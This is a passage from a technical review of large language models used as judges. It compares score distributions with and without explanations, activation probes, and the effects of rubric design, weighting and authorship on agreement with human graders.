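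The measured distributions fit this account. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's distribution on RewardBench averaged 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 after one. When GPT-4o chose between two responses, the average fell from 0.065 to 0.002. After an explanation, it put almost all its probability on a single choice each time, although more than a tenth of its choices were wrong.

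Ranking several responses at once gave a similar result. GPT-4o ranked six MT-Bench responses with 86.8% accuracy when it output the ranking directly, and 83.7% when it first wrote out its preference for every pair.

Small judges choosing the better of two responses were a large exception, because they were less accurate without an explanation. On MT-Bench, removing it cut Prometheus-2-7B's accuracy from 75.4% to 33.4%, well below the 50% expected from chance. Mistral-7B fell from 73.5% to 65.5% and Llama-3.1-8B from 80.0% to 76.5%. The researchers suggest that comparing two responses directly is hard for a small model, so the reasoning helps more than the loss of uncertainty hurts. Scoring both responses in one prompt avoided the problem, and Prometheus-2-7B reached 80.9% that way without an explanation.

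Wang and colleagues tried only one explanation prompt for each type of grading and didn't tune it. They also didn't average over many explanations, which would restore some of the lost spread but take more compute. Because they tested only single, short explanations, their results may not carry over to longer or better-directed reasoning.

### Reading the judge's activations

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, predicted human preferences from a judge's activations, the lists of numbers its layers compute before it outputs anything. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, on these activations and left the judge itself unchanged. The table gives average accuracy for 50 open judges on eight benchmarks. The second column shows how well a classifier could predict the human label from response length alone.

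| Benchmark | Length alone | Printed verdict | Both orders averaged | Probe | Probe's gain over averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 62.0% | 68.4% | 84.0% | +15.6 |
| LLMBar (adversarial) | 80% | 48.3% | 45.6% | 75.8% | +30.2 |
| RewardBench (easy) | 77% | 69.0% | 81.5% | 86.8% | +5.3 |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 62.6% | 69.7% | 73.9% | +4.2 |
| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 56.6% | 61.6% | 62.3% | +0.7 |
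| JudgeBench | 52% | 51.6% | 54.5% | 54.0% | −0.5 |
| PKU safety data | 51% | 56.4% | 60.8% | 62.2% | +1.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 55.1% | 58.2% | 56.3% | −1.9 |

The probe beat the printed verdict on all eight benchmarks, by an average of 11.7 points. About 40% of that gain can be had more easily by judging each pair of answers in both orders and averaging the results. Compared with this averaging, the probe helped a great deal on two benchmarks, a little on two more, and hardly at all on the other four.

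The large gains came where length predicts the answer. In LLMBar, the better-looking response is the worse one by design, and always choosing the shorter response scores 79.9%, higher than the probe in the table. The probe could have learned to favor shorter responses. To check, Mukherjee and Sitaram took a stronger probe, which scored 84.6% on LLMBar, and removed the influence of length and eight other surface features. It still scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels, so about half of its margin over chance didn't depend on those features.

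They also compared the probe with an instruction to ignore length and position. Across six judges and four benchmarks, the printed verdict was right 56.8% of the time without the instruction and 61.7% with it, while a probe trained on 256 human labels was right 68.2% of the time. That favours using the probe over adding to the prompt, but the advantage was again close to zero on JudgeBench and Chatbot Arena.

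On two other datasets, both in Indian languages, judges scored one response at a time against a rubric, and the probe did no better than the printed score. The researchers had predicted this because the judge sees no second response whose length or position could sway it. The rubric may also have helped, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Results on LLMBar weigh against reading only the output probabilities. If a judge's distribution favours the longer, worse response, its mean will favour that response too. On this benchmark, the gap between the probabilities of the two verdicts predicted which verdicts were right worse than chance. A judge misled by the table of doses in response B could be confidently wrong, and its probabilities would not reveal the error.

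### Closed models and missing reasons

Many developers can't read the probabilities of the judge they want to use. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) names OpenAI and DeepSeek as vendors that reveal them, but only for the 20 most probable tokens. That is enough for a choice between A and B, though on longer scales some scores can be missing. Even on a five-point scale, *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) had to assign a probability of 0.00001 to any score outside Gemini 2.5 Flash's top 20. A program that reads only the first token can also misread scores with several digits, taking an 85 for an 8, as happened in a check for *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026).

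Sampling many verdicts, as Liu and colleagues did with GPT-4, works with any model whose output varies between runs, but it means generating, say, 20 verdicts instead of one. Probes are even more demanding because they require human labels from the kind of task being graded and access to the model's weights, which rules out closed models.

Reasoning models make it harder to leave out the explanation. In *SLMJury* (2026), judges had to give a verdict within ten tokens, and the models that always think before answering used all ten on reasoning and never reached one. A program can read the probabilities after the reasoning ends, but by then they may be as narrow as GPT-4o's were after its explanations. None of Wang and colleagues' four judges was a reasoning model, so their advice to drop the explanation is hard to apply to many of today's strongest judges, though all of these can still be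 given a short rubric.

Probabilities also don't show an auditor the reasons for a verdict. If a judge puts 0.6 on response B in the warfarin pair, a hospital can send the pair to a pharmacist because of the uncertainty, but the number doesn't show what caused the uncertainty. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest having the judge write one explanation for each possible verdict. The pharmacist could then compare the best case for A with the best case for B, but neither would explain why the judge had put 0.6 on B, the wrong response.

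## Whether explicit criteria make grades more reliable

In several tests, researchers had a judge grade the same responses with and without criteria. Whether the criteria helped depended on what the researchers measured. Criteria can bring a judge's grades closer to human grades without making the judge's grades more repeatable, or the reverse. They can also change the kinds of mistakes a judge makes while leaving the number about the same.

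Leniency, which measures the last of these effects, is the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a bad response rather than rejects a good one. Suppose two judges each check 100 answers about drug interactions and get 95 right. If the first wrongly accepts five dangerous answers and the second wrongly rejects five safe ones, both are 95% accurate, but the first has a leniency of 100% and the second has a leniency of 0%.

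### Taking the criteria away

*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada, 2025) reports one such test on BiGGen Bench. This benchmark covers nine kinds of task, such as reasoning and tool use, and has handwritten criteria for each question. The full prompt contained the question, the response, a reference answer worth 5 out of 5, and a rubric that described in general terms what to assess and then what each score from 1 to 5 meant. The judge wrote feedback and then a score.

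The researchers sampled five scores for each response. They correlated the average with human scores and measured consistency among the five with Krippendorff's alpha.

| Prompt | GPT-4o, correlation with people | GPT-4o, consistency | Llama 3.1 70B, correlation with people | Llama 3.1 70B, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.908 | 0.641 | 0.806 |
| No criteria | 0.591 | 0.909 | 0.555 | 0.807 |
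| No reference answer | 0.638 | 0.921 | 0.581 | 0.824 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.896 | 0.346 | 0.758 |

Removing the criteria lowered GPT-4o's correlation with people by 0.075 and Llama's by 0.086. Removing the reference answer lowered both correlations by less. Both drops were also larger than GPT-4 Turbo's gain from a full rubric in Murugadoss and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because a judge can't easily guess criteria written for one particular question.

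Removing only the criteria barely changed GPT-4o's consistency. It gave much the same score on each of its five attempts, but those scores matched the human scores less well. This suggests that GPT-4o has a fairly stable standard of its own, as Zheng and colleagues supposed, and that this standard differs somewhat from the graders'. However, when GPT-4o gave scores without writing feedback first, removing the criteria cut its consistency from 0.912 to 0.818.

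Yamauchi and colleagues also measured consistency on EvalBiasBench, which contains correct answers and answers designed to exploit judges' biases. For this benchmark, GPT-4o wrote criteria meant to lower the scores of the bias-exploiting answers. Removing the criteria reduced consistency from 0.865 to 0.839 for GPT-4o and from 0.768 to 0.725 for Llama. These drops are small, though the researchers call them noticeable.

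The BiGGen Bench result probably overstates the benefit of rubrics a little. The human graders likely scored with the same criteria in front of them, and if so, part of the gain comes from telling the judge which criteria they used. That still helps a developer whose rubric expresses what they want, but it doesn't show that the criteria make a judge better at recognising quality in general. Much of the rubric's wording may also be unnecessary, since describing only the scores of 1 and 5 worked about as well as describing all five.

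### Criteria that shift from pair to pair

A judge can give one response the same score every time and still apply different standards to different comparisons. Suppose the chatbot gives a third answer to the warfarin question, response C, which is vague but kind. The judge picks A over B for accuracy, B over C for detail, and C over A for tone. A reader could defend each verdict, but no ranking of the three responses is consistent with all of them. Feng and colleagues call this "situational preference", meaning that the judge's criteria change with the answers it is comparing.

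Their SAGE tests look for such contradictions without using human labels. The judge compares every pair of answers to a question, in both orders, and can declare a tie. The first measure, intra-pair instability (IPI), is the share of pairs on which the two orders produce conflicting verdicts. With $n$ answers there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so

$$\text{IPI} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with conflicting verdicts}}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

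The second, weak total order violation (TOV), is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all of them to fit a single ranking, with ties allowed.

Three responses form three pairs, and judging each pair in both orders produces six verdicts. Suppose the judge in the example prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A in both orders. Its IPI is 0 because its preferences don't change with the order. Its TOV is 2 because the ranking A, B, C contradicts both verdicts on A and C, and no other ranking contradicts fewer. Now suppose the judge still prefers A to B and B to C, but picks whichever of A and C comes first. One pair in three is unstable, so IPI is 0.33. The ranking A, B, C now contradicts only one verdict, so TOV is 1.

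SAGE has 650 questions with six answers each, which makes 15 pairs and 30 verdicts per question. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of 13 general-purpose judges, had an IPI of 0.072 on the easy version and 0.250 on the hard one, and its TOV rose from 1.09 to 4.08.

The two measures overlap more than their definitions suggest. Every unstable pair requires at least one changed verdict, so the average TOV is at least 15 times the IPI. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard version, that minimum is 3.75, and the actual average is 4.08. Circular preferences like the one in the example add little, so TOV mostly counts the effects of presentation order a second time.

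To test whether shifting criteria caused the instability, Feng and colleagues had the judge write one rubric for each question and use it for every pair of answers. On the hard version, this cut IPI by 16.1% and TOV by 11.0%. These reductions are relative, so a judge that gave conflicting verdicts on 40 of 100 pairs would still do so on about 34. The researchers conclude that judges have extreme situational preferences. More than four fifths of the instability remained with the fixed rubric, so something other than shifting criteria must explain most of it, unless the judges failed to follow their own rubrics.

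The usual SAGE prompt also includes criteria, since it uses the MT-Bench wording, which lists six general qualities. The experiment therefore supports using criteria written for the question over a general list, which is consistent with the results from BiGGen Bench. It can't show that keeping the rubric fixed helped, because the judge may simply have benefited from thinking about the question before it read the answers. Having the judge write a new rubric for every pair would separate the two explanations.

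SAGE also can't show that the verdicts became more accurate. Among the 13 judges, those with a higher IPI tended to make more errors on RewardBench 2, with a rank correlation of 0.89. But stronger models tend to be both steadier and more accurate, so the correlation doesn't mean that making one model steadier will make it more accurate.

### Steadier grades that are no closer to people's

Choi and colleagues found a similar gap when they gave judges more detailed instructions for scoring chatbot dialogues. They first measured how sensitive the judges were to typos, extra line breaks and synonyms in the prompt. For each version of the prompt, they estimated how widely quality varied among dialogues with the same score. They then divided the standard deviation of these estimates by their mean, and treated a result of up to 0.10 as acceptable.

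They also measured how well the scores separated good dialogues from bad ones:

$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\theta})}{\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\theta}) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}$$

Here $\hat{\theta}$ is an estimate of a dialogue's quality based on the judge's scores, and $\sigma^2$ is the uncertainty of that estimate. A value of 0.7 means that 70% of the variation reflects differences in quality as the judge perceives it and 30% is measurement error.

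With the detailed instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash became less sensitive to the trivial edits on all five criteria. Its sensitivity on naturalness, for example, fell from 0.29 to 0.12. But $\rho$ stayed within 0.03 of its earlier value on every criterion. Most other judges also became less sensitive, though not on every criterion. Llama 4 Scout's sensitivity on naturalness rose from 0.33 to 0.44. The extra detail mostly made scores depend less on incidental wording, and did little to improve how well the judges assessed quality.

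Han and Kim's clearer rubrics raised agreement between judges on news summaries, but not agreement with experts. Rewriting the most disputed clauses raised alpha by 0.090 over the original rubric. As a control, Han and Kim rewrote the same number of clauses chosen at random from the rest, which raised alpha by 0.016. So the judges' disagreements did show where the rubric was ambiguous.

Even so, the judges agreed with people slightly more after the random rewrites on all three datasets. On news summaries, the judges' average score had a Kendall correlation with expert scores of 0.516 after the random rewrites and 0.494 after the targeted ones. The differences are small enough to be due to chance. If they are real, a likely reason is that the editing model chose its own interpretation of each ambiguous phrase. Suppose the full warfarin prompt asks whether a response "warns of serious risks",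 and an editor changes this to "lists every serious risk". All the judges might then mark down response A for its brevity, while a pharmacist would be satisfied with its warning about bleeding.

### A longer prompt and a stricter judge

The main evidence against detailed prompts comes from Vaugrante and Hagendorff, who used ten reasoning models as judges, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In one experiment, the judges marked Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 questions as correct or incorrect. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard exam questions, and the judges always saw the verified answer to each one.

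Each model used three prompts. The minimal one gave a basic instruction. The short one added more detailed instructions and four examples. The long one added principles for deciding what counts as correct, a step-by-step procedure and 14 examples. Each model ran with each prompt at two levels of reasoning effort, making 60 combinations. Reasoning effort affected neither accuracy nor leniency. Each row of the table covers 12,000 verdicts, and the last two columns are calculated from the leniency and the number of errors.

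| Prompt | Accuracy | Leniency | Errors | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 96.6% | 81.3% | 406 | 330 | 76 |
| Short, with examples | 96.8% | 73.3% | 386 | 283 | 103 |
| Long, with examples | 96.0% | 52.4% | 475 | 249 | 226 |

The long prompt accepted about a quarter fewer wrong answers than the minimal prompt but rejected three times as many right ones, and it made more errors overall. On these figures, the long prompt is still better if accepting a wrong answer does at least about twice as much harm as rejecting a right one. A hospital that screens advice about blood thinners would probably prefer it.

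The averages also hide large differences between models. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra together made 54 errors with the minimal prompt and 154 with the long one, while the other eight models' combined errors fell from 352 to 321. Leniency fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 5.

The judges may have been stricter partly because they followed the long prompt. It instructed them to mark a response incorrect for one critical error, even if the final answer looked plausible, and to check the reasoning behind a final answer that matched the verified one. A judge that rejected a right answer because of faulty reasoning was following these rules. But Vaugrante and Hagendorff took most of their labels from the judges themselves. If at least 90% of the 60 combinations agreed on an item, the majority verdict became the label. Two thirds of those combinations used the other prompts, so some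 of the 226 rejections may count as errors only because most of the combinations had different instructions.

The accuracy figures are consistent with this. All 60 combinations agreed on 429 items, which therefore count as correct by construction. On the 124 items with at least 90% but not complete agreement, the long prompt lowered accuracy from 98.1% to 93.6%. On the 47 most disputed items, which the researchers labelled by hand, it raised accuracy from 61.8% to 66.3%, but that gain wasn't statistically significant.

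The experiment also can't isolate the effect of criteria, because the prompts with more criteria also had more examples. The examples alone might have made the judges stricter. A fourth prompt with the principles but no examples would help separate the two effects.

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of prompt. Switching models changed accuracy by an average of 1.2 percentage points and leniency by 23.2, compared with 0.4 and 18.1 for switching prompts. Across all prompts, leniency ranged from 41.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 97.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, whose leniency may have been higher because a related model had written the answers. If a judge is too lenient, it is therefore worth trying another model as well as another rubric.

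### Guessing the verdict from the rubric alone

The case for explicit criteria assumes that the judge compares the response with them. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) questioned this in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* by training a classifier to predict a judge's verdicts from the text of each criterion alone. The judge was a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which decided whether responses from other small models met each criterion. The criteria came from the medical benchmark HealthBench and from ResearchRubrics, a set of research queries, both of which have separate criteria for each item.

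On the main HealthBench data, always guessing the more common verdict would have been right 78% to 89% of the time, depending on which model wrote the responses. The researchers therefore also reported balanced accuracy, which averages the classifier's accuracy on passes and on failures, so that any constant guess scores 50%. The classifier's balanced accuracy was 80% to 88%. Criteria that the judge marked as failed tended to be longer and more often contained words such as "not" and "fail". The classifier also performed above chance on ResearchRubrics.

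A judge that read the responses carefully could produce the same result, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. Most answers to the warfarin question would meet "tells the user to consult a doctor", and very few would meet "gives the size of the increase in bleeding risk", so anyone could predict most of a perfect judge's verdicts on these criteria without reading the answers. It would help to know how well the same classifier predicts physicians' verdicts. If it did equally well, it would be inferring the difficulty of each criterion from its text, not detecting a flaw in the judge.

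Bagaria and colleagues recognised that difficulty was a problem and ran two further tests. In the first, another small model, Mistral-7B, wrote one response meant to meet a criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge got both right in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. It gave both responses the same verdict in 44%, and in the remaining 18% it passed the bad response and failed the good one. A judge that tossed a coin for each response would get both right 25% of the time. The researchers checked the pairs by hand, but some responses may still not have met or violated the criterion as intended.

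In the second test, the researchers kept the response and reversed the criterion. The verdict reversed in 16.8% of cases for responses by Google's Gemma and 32.2% for those by Llama. This result is harder to interpret, because a response can fail both versions of the criterion. For example, a response that never mentions doctors meets neither "advises the user to see a doctor" nor "advises the user not to see a doctor". The judge failed the response on both versions in 82% of the cases with Gemma.

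The researchers say they haven't established a cause, and they tested only one judge, a 7-billion-parameter model far weaker than current ones. The first reversal test is still a sensible check for anyone using a rubric. A developer can write a few responses that each break one criterion and see whether the grades reflect the violations. If they don't, the rubric isn't controlling the grades.

### Where criteria help most

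Explicit criteria help a judge less when it has a reference answer, probably because it can infer many of the criteria from that answer. Yamauchi and colleagues found that criteria raised GPT-4o's correlation with human judgments by 0.075 when the judge had a reference answer and by 0.151 when it didn't. For Llama, the gains were 0.086 and 0.235. This pattern helps reconcile their results with those from Humanity's Last Exam, where the judges always had the verified answer, which left little for criteria to add. A rubric should matter less for marking arithmetic against an answer key than for grading cover letters.

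Criteria also seem to matter more when people disagree about what a word means. In their other experiment, Vaugrante and Hagendorff had judges rate 501 sentences for sentiment (how positive they were) and 521 for toxicity (how offensive they were), then compared the results with average human ratings on a scale from 1 to 7. Replacing the minimal prompt with the long one reduced the average error per sentence from 0.68 to 0.50 points for toxicity, but only from 0.39 to 0.36 for sentiment. The human raters had also agreed less about toxicity (alpha of 0.68) than about sentiment (0.86).

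Some of the improvement on toxicity came from helping judges use an awkward scale, which ran from −3 to 3, rather than from clearer criteria. The examples in the prompts were sentences that people had already rated, chosen partly because the raters agreed on them, so the judge could see how human graders used the scale. A few rated examples may help a judge more than a definition does when the term is one like "toxic".

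Subjective criteria remain difficult for AI judges even when the prompt states them. Naming a quality directs the judge's attention to it, but the judge still has to guess how much is enough. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three AI judges with human experts on 100 samples. The judges agreed with the experts 78% to 84% of the time on whether a response addressed the requirements, but only 50% to 66% of the time on clear execution. They were also stricter than the experts about individual rubric items. When the experts failed an item, the judges agreed in 89% to 98% of cases, but they also failed items that the experts had passed. The researchers think the judges were less willing to accept partial fulfilment.

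The evidence about weaker judges is mixed. Llama 3.1 70B declined more than GPT-4o whenever Yamauchi and colleagues removed something from the prompt, and two of the smallest judges in Murugadoss and colleagues' experiment gained the most from a full rubric. When Han and Kim tested judges on news summaries, clearer rubrics made the small judges GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite more consistent from run to run, but made Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 less consistent. But Thakur and colleagues found that longer instructions made weak judges worse at marking trivia answers.

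These findings are compatible if a weaker judge can gain more from a rubric but is also more easily confused by a long one. For a weak judge, a few specific criteria are probably safer than several pages of guidance.

A strong judge needs criteria mainly for information it can't get any other way, such as a hospital's own rule about when to send a user to a pharmacist.

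## How criteria and score levels should be written

One criterion in the full warfarin prompt is "safety, whether it warns of serious risks and tells the user whom to ask". A pharmacist would probably apply it sensibly, but an AI judge would have to guess several things. The criterion contains two requirements, and a response could meet one and miss the other. It doesn't specify which risks are serious, whether "take care with this medicine" counts as a warning, or how much a missing warning should lower the score. A rubric writer has to settle each of these points, and there is experimental evidence on most of them.

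### One grade or several

The obvious fix is to split the criterion into "warns of serious risks" and "tells the user whom to ask", and have the judge grade each part. Huynh and colleagues tested this kind of splitting on two tasks, with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B as judges. In the first, the judges scored school essays that people had given an overall score and separate scores for qualities such as organisation and word choice. In the second, the judges checked whether 250 chatbot outputs followed their instructions. Experts had rated each output from 1 to 5 and answered yes/no questions about its individual requirements.

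The judges graded the separate criteria in three ways. The table shows the Kendall correlation between their grades and human grades. The essay figures are averages over 13 criteria.

| Judge and task | All criteria in one call | One call per criterion | One call per criterion, with context and three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, essays | 0.549 | 0.552 | 0.604 |
| Llama, essays | 0.574 | 0.603 | 0.598 |
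| GPT-4o, instruction following | 0.167 | 0.464 | 0.471 |
| Llama, instruction following | 0.166 | 0.445 | 0.426 |

On essays, the context and examples raised GPT-4o's correlation by 0.05, while separate calls barely raised it. Llama's correlation rose by 0.03 with separate calls but did not improve with the context and examples, which significantly lowered its agreement with people on three of the five criteria for one essay question.

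On instruction following, separate calls nearly tripled the correlation for both judges. When the judges answered all the yes/no questions at once, they leaned heavily towards "yes", perhaps because an early impression of the output carried over to every requirement. The examples made little difference. They came from other instructions and so illustrated other requirements, whereas the essay examples answered the same question as the essay being graded. For the warfarin pair, a scored answer about the same two drugs would probably help more than one about hay fever.

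Several separate grades weren't always better than one overall grade. On instruction following, GPT-4o's overall ratings had a correlation of 0.54 with the experts' overall ratings, compared with 0.46 for the separate answers. Huynh and colleagues suggest that a simple count of "yes" answers treats every requirement as equally important. Part of the gap may also come from the correlation measure. The experts answered only yes or no, while the judge gave probabilities. Because the experts' answers contain so many ties, this version of Kendall's coefficient can't exceed about 0.71 for individual answers, even if the judge ranks every "yes" above every "no".

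The researchers attribute the essay results to the complexity of the overall rubrics. On the one essay question with a complicated overall rubric, GPT-4o matched people slightly better on four of the five separate criteria than on the overall grade. On the other two questions, which had simpler overall rubrics, the overall grade matched people as well as or better than most of the separate grades. But Llama's results don't fit this explanation, because on the complicated rubric its overall grade matched people better than any of its separate grades did. Keeping each criterion simple is still sensible, but this experiment only weakly supports it.

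*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for judging criteria one at a time. It is a test of 3,486 yes/no criteria applied to real chatbot responses. To build it, the researchers had four strong models check each response against its whole list of criteria. They kept only the criteria on which the models disagreed, and had the same models judge each of those separately. The models then agreed in 2,034 cases, which became the easy part of the test. In a direct comparison of the two methods, judges were also more accurate with one criterion at a time than with a full list.

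The drawback of judging each criterion in a separate call is that a rubric with 26 criteria needs 26 calls per response, or 78 with a panel of three judges. *Autorubric* reduces the cost by caching the part of the prompt that stays the same.

### General criteria or criteria for the question

A criterion written for one question can name the specific risk, such as "Says that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding", whereas "Warns of serious risks" could apply to any question about medicines. The specific criterion contains the fact, so the judge doesn't have to decide which risks are serious or know any pharmacology.

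Chen and colleagues call a rubric atomic when each criterion is a single yes/no statement, and one of their examples is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. Physicians wrote its criteria and, as *Rubricon* (2026) notes, weighted them by importance. Desirable content has positive points and harmful content has negative points. The score is the total for all the criteria that a response meets, divided by the most points it could have earned:

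$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\, w_i > 0} w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the number of points for criterion $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the response meets that criterion and 0 if not. The table below shows a possible rubric of this type for the warfarin question. Suppose that the 300-word response B also lists black stools as a warning sign and mentions asking about another painkiller.

| Criterion | Points | Response A | Response B |
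|---|---|---|---|
| Says that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding | +8 | Met | Not met |
| Tells the user not to take ibuprofen unless a doctor or pharmacist agrees | +7 | Met | Not met |
| Names a sign of bleeding that needs urgent care | +3 | Not met | Met |
| Suggests asking about a different painkiller | +2 | Not met | Met |
| States that the combination is usually safe | −9 | Not met | Met |

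The positive points add up to 20. Response A earns 15 and scores 0.75. Response B earns 3 + 2 − 9 = −4 and scores −0.2, which *Autorubric*'s version of the formula would raise to 0. Without the weights and the penalty, the responses would tie at two criteria out of four.

The wording of the last criterion matters because the judge subtracts points when a response meets it. Putting "Does not say that the combination is safe" next to −9 points would penalise every good response.

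Under these weights, a response that gave all four pieces of good advice but concluded that the combination is usually safe would still score 11/20, or 0.55. If one dangerous sentence should fail the whole response, the rubric needs a bigger penalty or a separate rule. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, use a similar formula with weights from −5 to 5, and treat any criterion with a weight of 4 or 5 in either direction as mandatory. They point out that a score of 60% can mean either that a response lacks polish or that it has dangerous gaps. A developer can tell which by checking the mandatory criteria separately.

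Lists of positive criteria also tend to reward length, since a longer response has more chances to meet them. When Sharma and colleagues graded long reports by three research agents, length and score correlated at 0.24 to 0.28 for two of the agents. Longer reports deserve some of this advantage because they often contain more useful information. But for a user who needs a quick answer about a painkiller, the rubric might include a small penalty for padding.

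Yes/no criteria can be hard to apply. In the easy part of Pan and colleagues' test, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 84%, where 50% is chance. In the hard part, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored 56%, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 83% and OpenAI's o3 scored 85%. The hard part consists of criteria on which the four models still disagreed when they judged them separately. Two reasoning models, one of them o3, then supplied the labels, so o3's score is inflated. People who checked a sample of labels from the whole test agreed with 85% of them.

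Most judges struggled most with instructions with several linked parts, probably because they had to work out which part of the response each criterion referred to. Rubric writers can remove that step by including the location in the criterion, as in "the first paragraph tells the user whether to take ibuprofen".

Some responses only partly meet a criterion, for example by saying "there may be some bleeding" when a stronger warning is needed. Sharma and colleagues tried adding a third verdict, "partially satisfied", worth half the points. They measured agreement with experts by macro F1, which averages how well the judge recognises each verdict and has a maximum of 1. Their three judges scored 0.72 to 0.76 with two verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity.

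The gap makes the problem look larger than it is. A judge that guessed at random would score about 0.50 with two equally common verdicts and 0.33 with three, so a large part of the gap comes from having fewer verdicts to confuse. The number of verdicts also didn't change the ranking of the three research agents. *Autorubric*'s test on 100 chatbot conversations is similarly ambiguous. Gemini-3-Flash matched the label 87% of the time on the one yes/no criterion and 38% to 58% of the time on the four graded criteria, but its graded scores were within one level of the label 85% to 93% of the time.

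Two verdicts are a good default when a criterion covers a fact that a response either includes or omits. If the partial cases matter, splitting the criterion is often better than adding a middle verdict. For example, the two criteria "says that the combination can cause bleeding" and "makes clear that the bleeding can be serious" would separate a weak warning from a strong one.

### Who should write them

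Rubrics this specific take a lot of work. Sharma and colleagues' benchmark, which has 101 research questions and 2,593 criteria, took more than 2,800 hours of human labour, or about 28 hours per question. For each question, one expert drafted the criteria, a second revised them with the first, and a third did a final review.

Sharma and colleagues tested two changes to the wording of their criteria. In the first, they added short examples in brackets, as in "Says that taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding (e.g. 'can cause serious bleeding', 'makes a stomach bleed more likely')". In the second, a language model expanded each criterion with its own qualifiers and examples. The table shows the judge's macro F1 against the experts for reports by each research agent.

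| Verdicts and agent | Experts' criteria, no examples | Experts' criteria, with examples | Rewritten by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two verdicts, Perplexity | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.508 |
| Two verdicts, Gemini | 0.733 | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| Two verdicts, OpenAI | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.528 |
| Three verdicts, Perplexity | 0.523 | 0.559 | 0.371 |
| Three verdicts, Gemini | 0.539 | 0.567 | 0.417 |
| Three verdicts, OpenAI | 0.532 | 0.557 | 0.387 |

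The examples raised agreement by 1 to 4 points in every row. Automatic rewriting lowered agreement by 15 to 22 points, and the judge that chose between two verdicts then did little better than random guessing. The researchers think the rewriting changed the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. The same may have happened to the rubrics that Han and Kim had a model clarify.

The experts probably graded the reports against the original wording. If so, the judge was applying different criteria from theirs and some loss of agreement was inevitable, so the experiment doesn't show that the rewritten criteria were bad in themselves. Still, a developer who has experts label data with one rubric should check any "improved" version against those labels before giving it to the judge.

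Other researchers are more positive about machine-written criteria. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) gave five models descriptions of four grading tasks and had each model write its own criteria. The models typically wrote five to eight per task. When they were given only the task description, 67% to 92% of their distinct criteria matched one in the human rubric, depending on the model. They also applied their own criteria fairly consistently. GPT-4o's scores for chatbot responses were the same with and without scored examples in the prompt 85% of the time, though for news summaries this fell to 59%.

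These results are compatible with the damage from rewriting, partly because the researchers measured different things. Siro and colleagues counted a criterion as a match if it covered the same quality as a human one, such as coherence. A model can choose sensible headings and still grade differently from an expert under each one. For the warfarin question, almost any model would propose accuracy, safety and clarity, but those headings don't specify whether "take care" is an adequate warning.

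Results also varied by task, and Siro and colleagues' models did best with everyday conversation. When several models scored dialogues using criteria written by Llama, Krippendorff's alpha between them was 0.73 to 0.81, but on summaries of biomedical papers it was −0.04 to 0.16. With the human rubric, the judges' scores still correlated far better with human scores on dialogues (0.77 to 0.82) than on the biomedical summaries (−0.09 to 0.30). A criterion can supply knowledge that the judge lacks if it states the relevant fact, but a general heading such as "informativeness" can't, whoever writes it.

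*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared model-written and human-written criteria on the same pairs of responses. The researchers selected 1,147 pairs that are hard to judge, many because the worse response is longer, better formatted or more confident in tone. Because of this selection, ordinary judges did worse than chance, choosing the better response in only 40% to 47% of pairs. Judges that first wrote their own criteria reached about 58%. Human-written criteria raised accuracy by 27 percentage points over model-written ones.

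A model's own criteria seem to be better than none but much worse than an expert's, at least on pairs chosen to mislead. Zhang and colleagues found that models were good at checking requirements stated in the question but often missed unstated ones. An expert knows that a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks and accessible routes. Similarly, a pharmacist would want an answer about ibuprofen to mention the signs of internal bleeding, even though the user doesn't ask for them.

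Each human-written rubric in this experiment had two to ten yes/no criteria, usually four to six, and each criterion contained exactly one requirement. The writers saw the question but not the responses, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to a response they already liked. Two people wrote each rubric independently, and a senior reviewer merged the two versions and removed anything subjective or inessential. A hospital could likewise have two pharmacists independently write rubrics for its most important questions, then have a senior reviewer merge them.

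For the rest, a model could write the first draft and a pharmacist could correct it. Sharma and colleagues avoided this shortcut because they feared that reviewers would anchor on the draft and miss what it left out. A reviewer can reduce the risk by noting what a good answer needs before opening the draft.

### Which score levels to describe

Some qualities don't reduce well to yes or no. A response might be clear in places and confusing in others, so a rubric writer may prefer to grade clarity from 1 to 5. A traditional rubric describes all five levels. Levels 2, 3 and 4 are the hardest to write, and their descriptions often differ only in words such as "somewhat", "mostly" and "largely".

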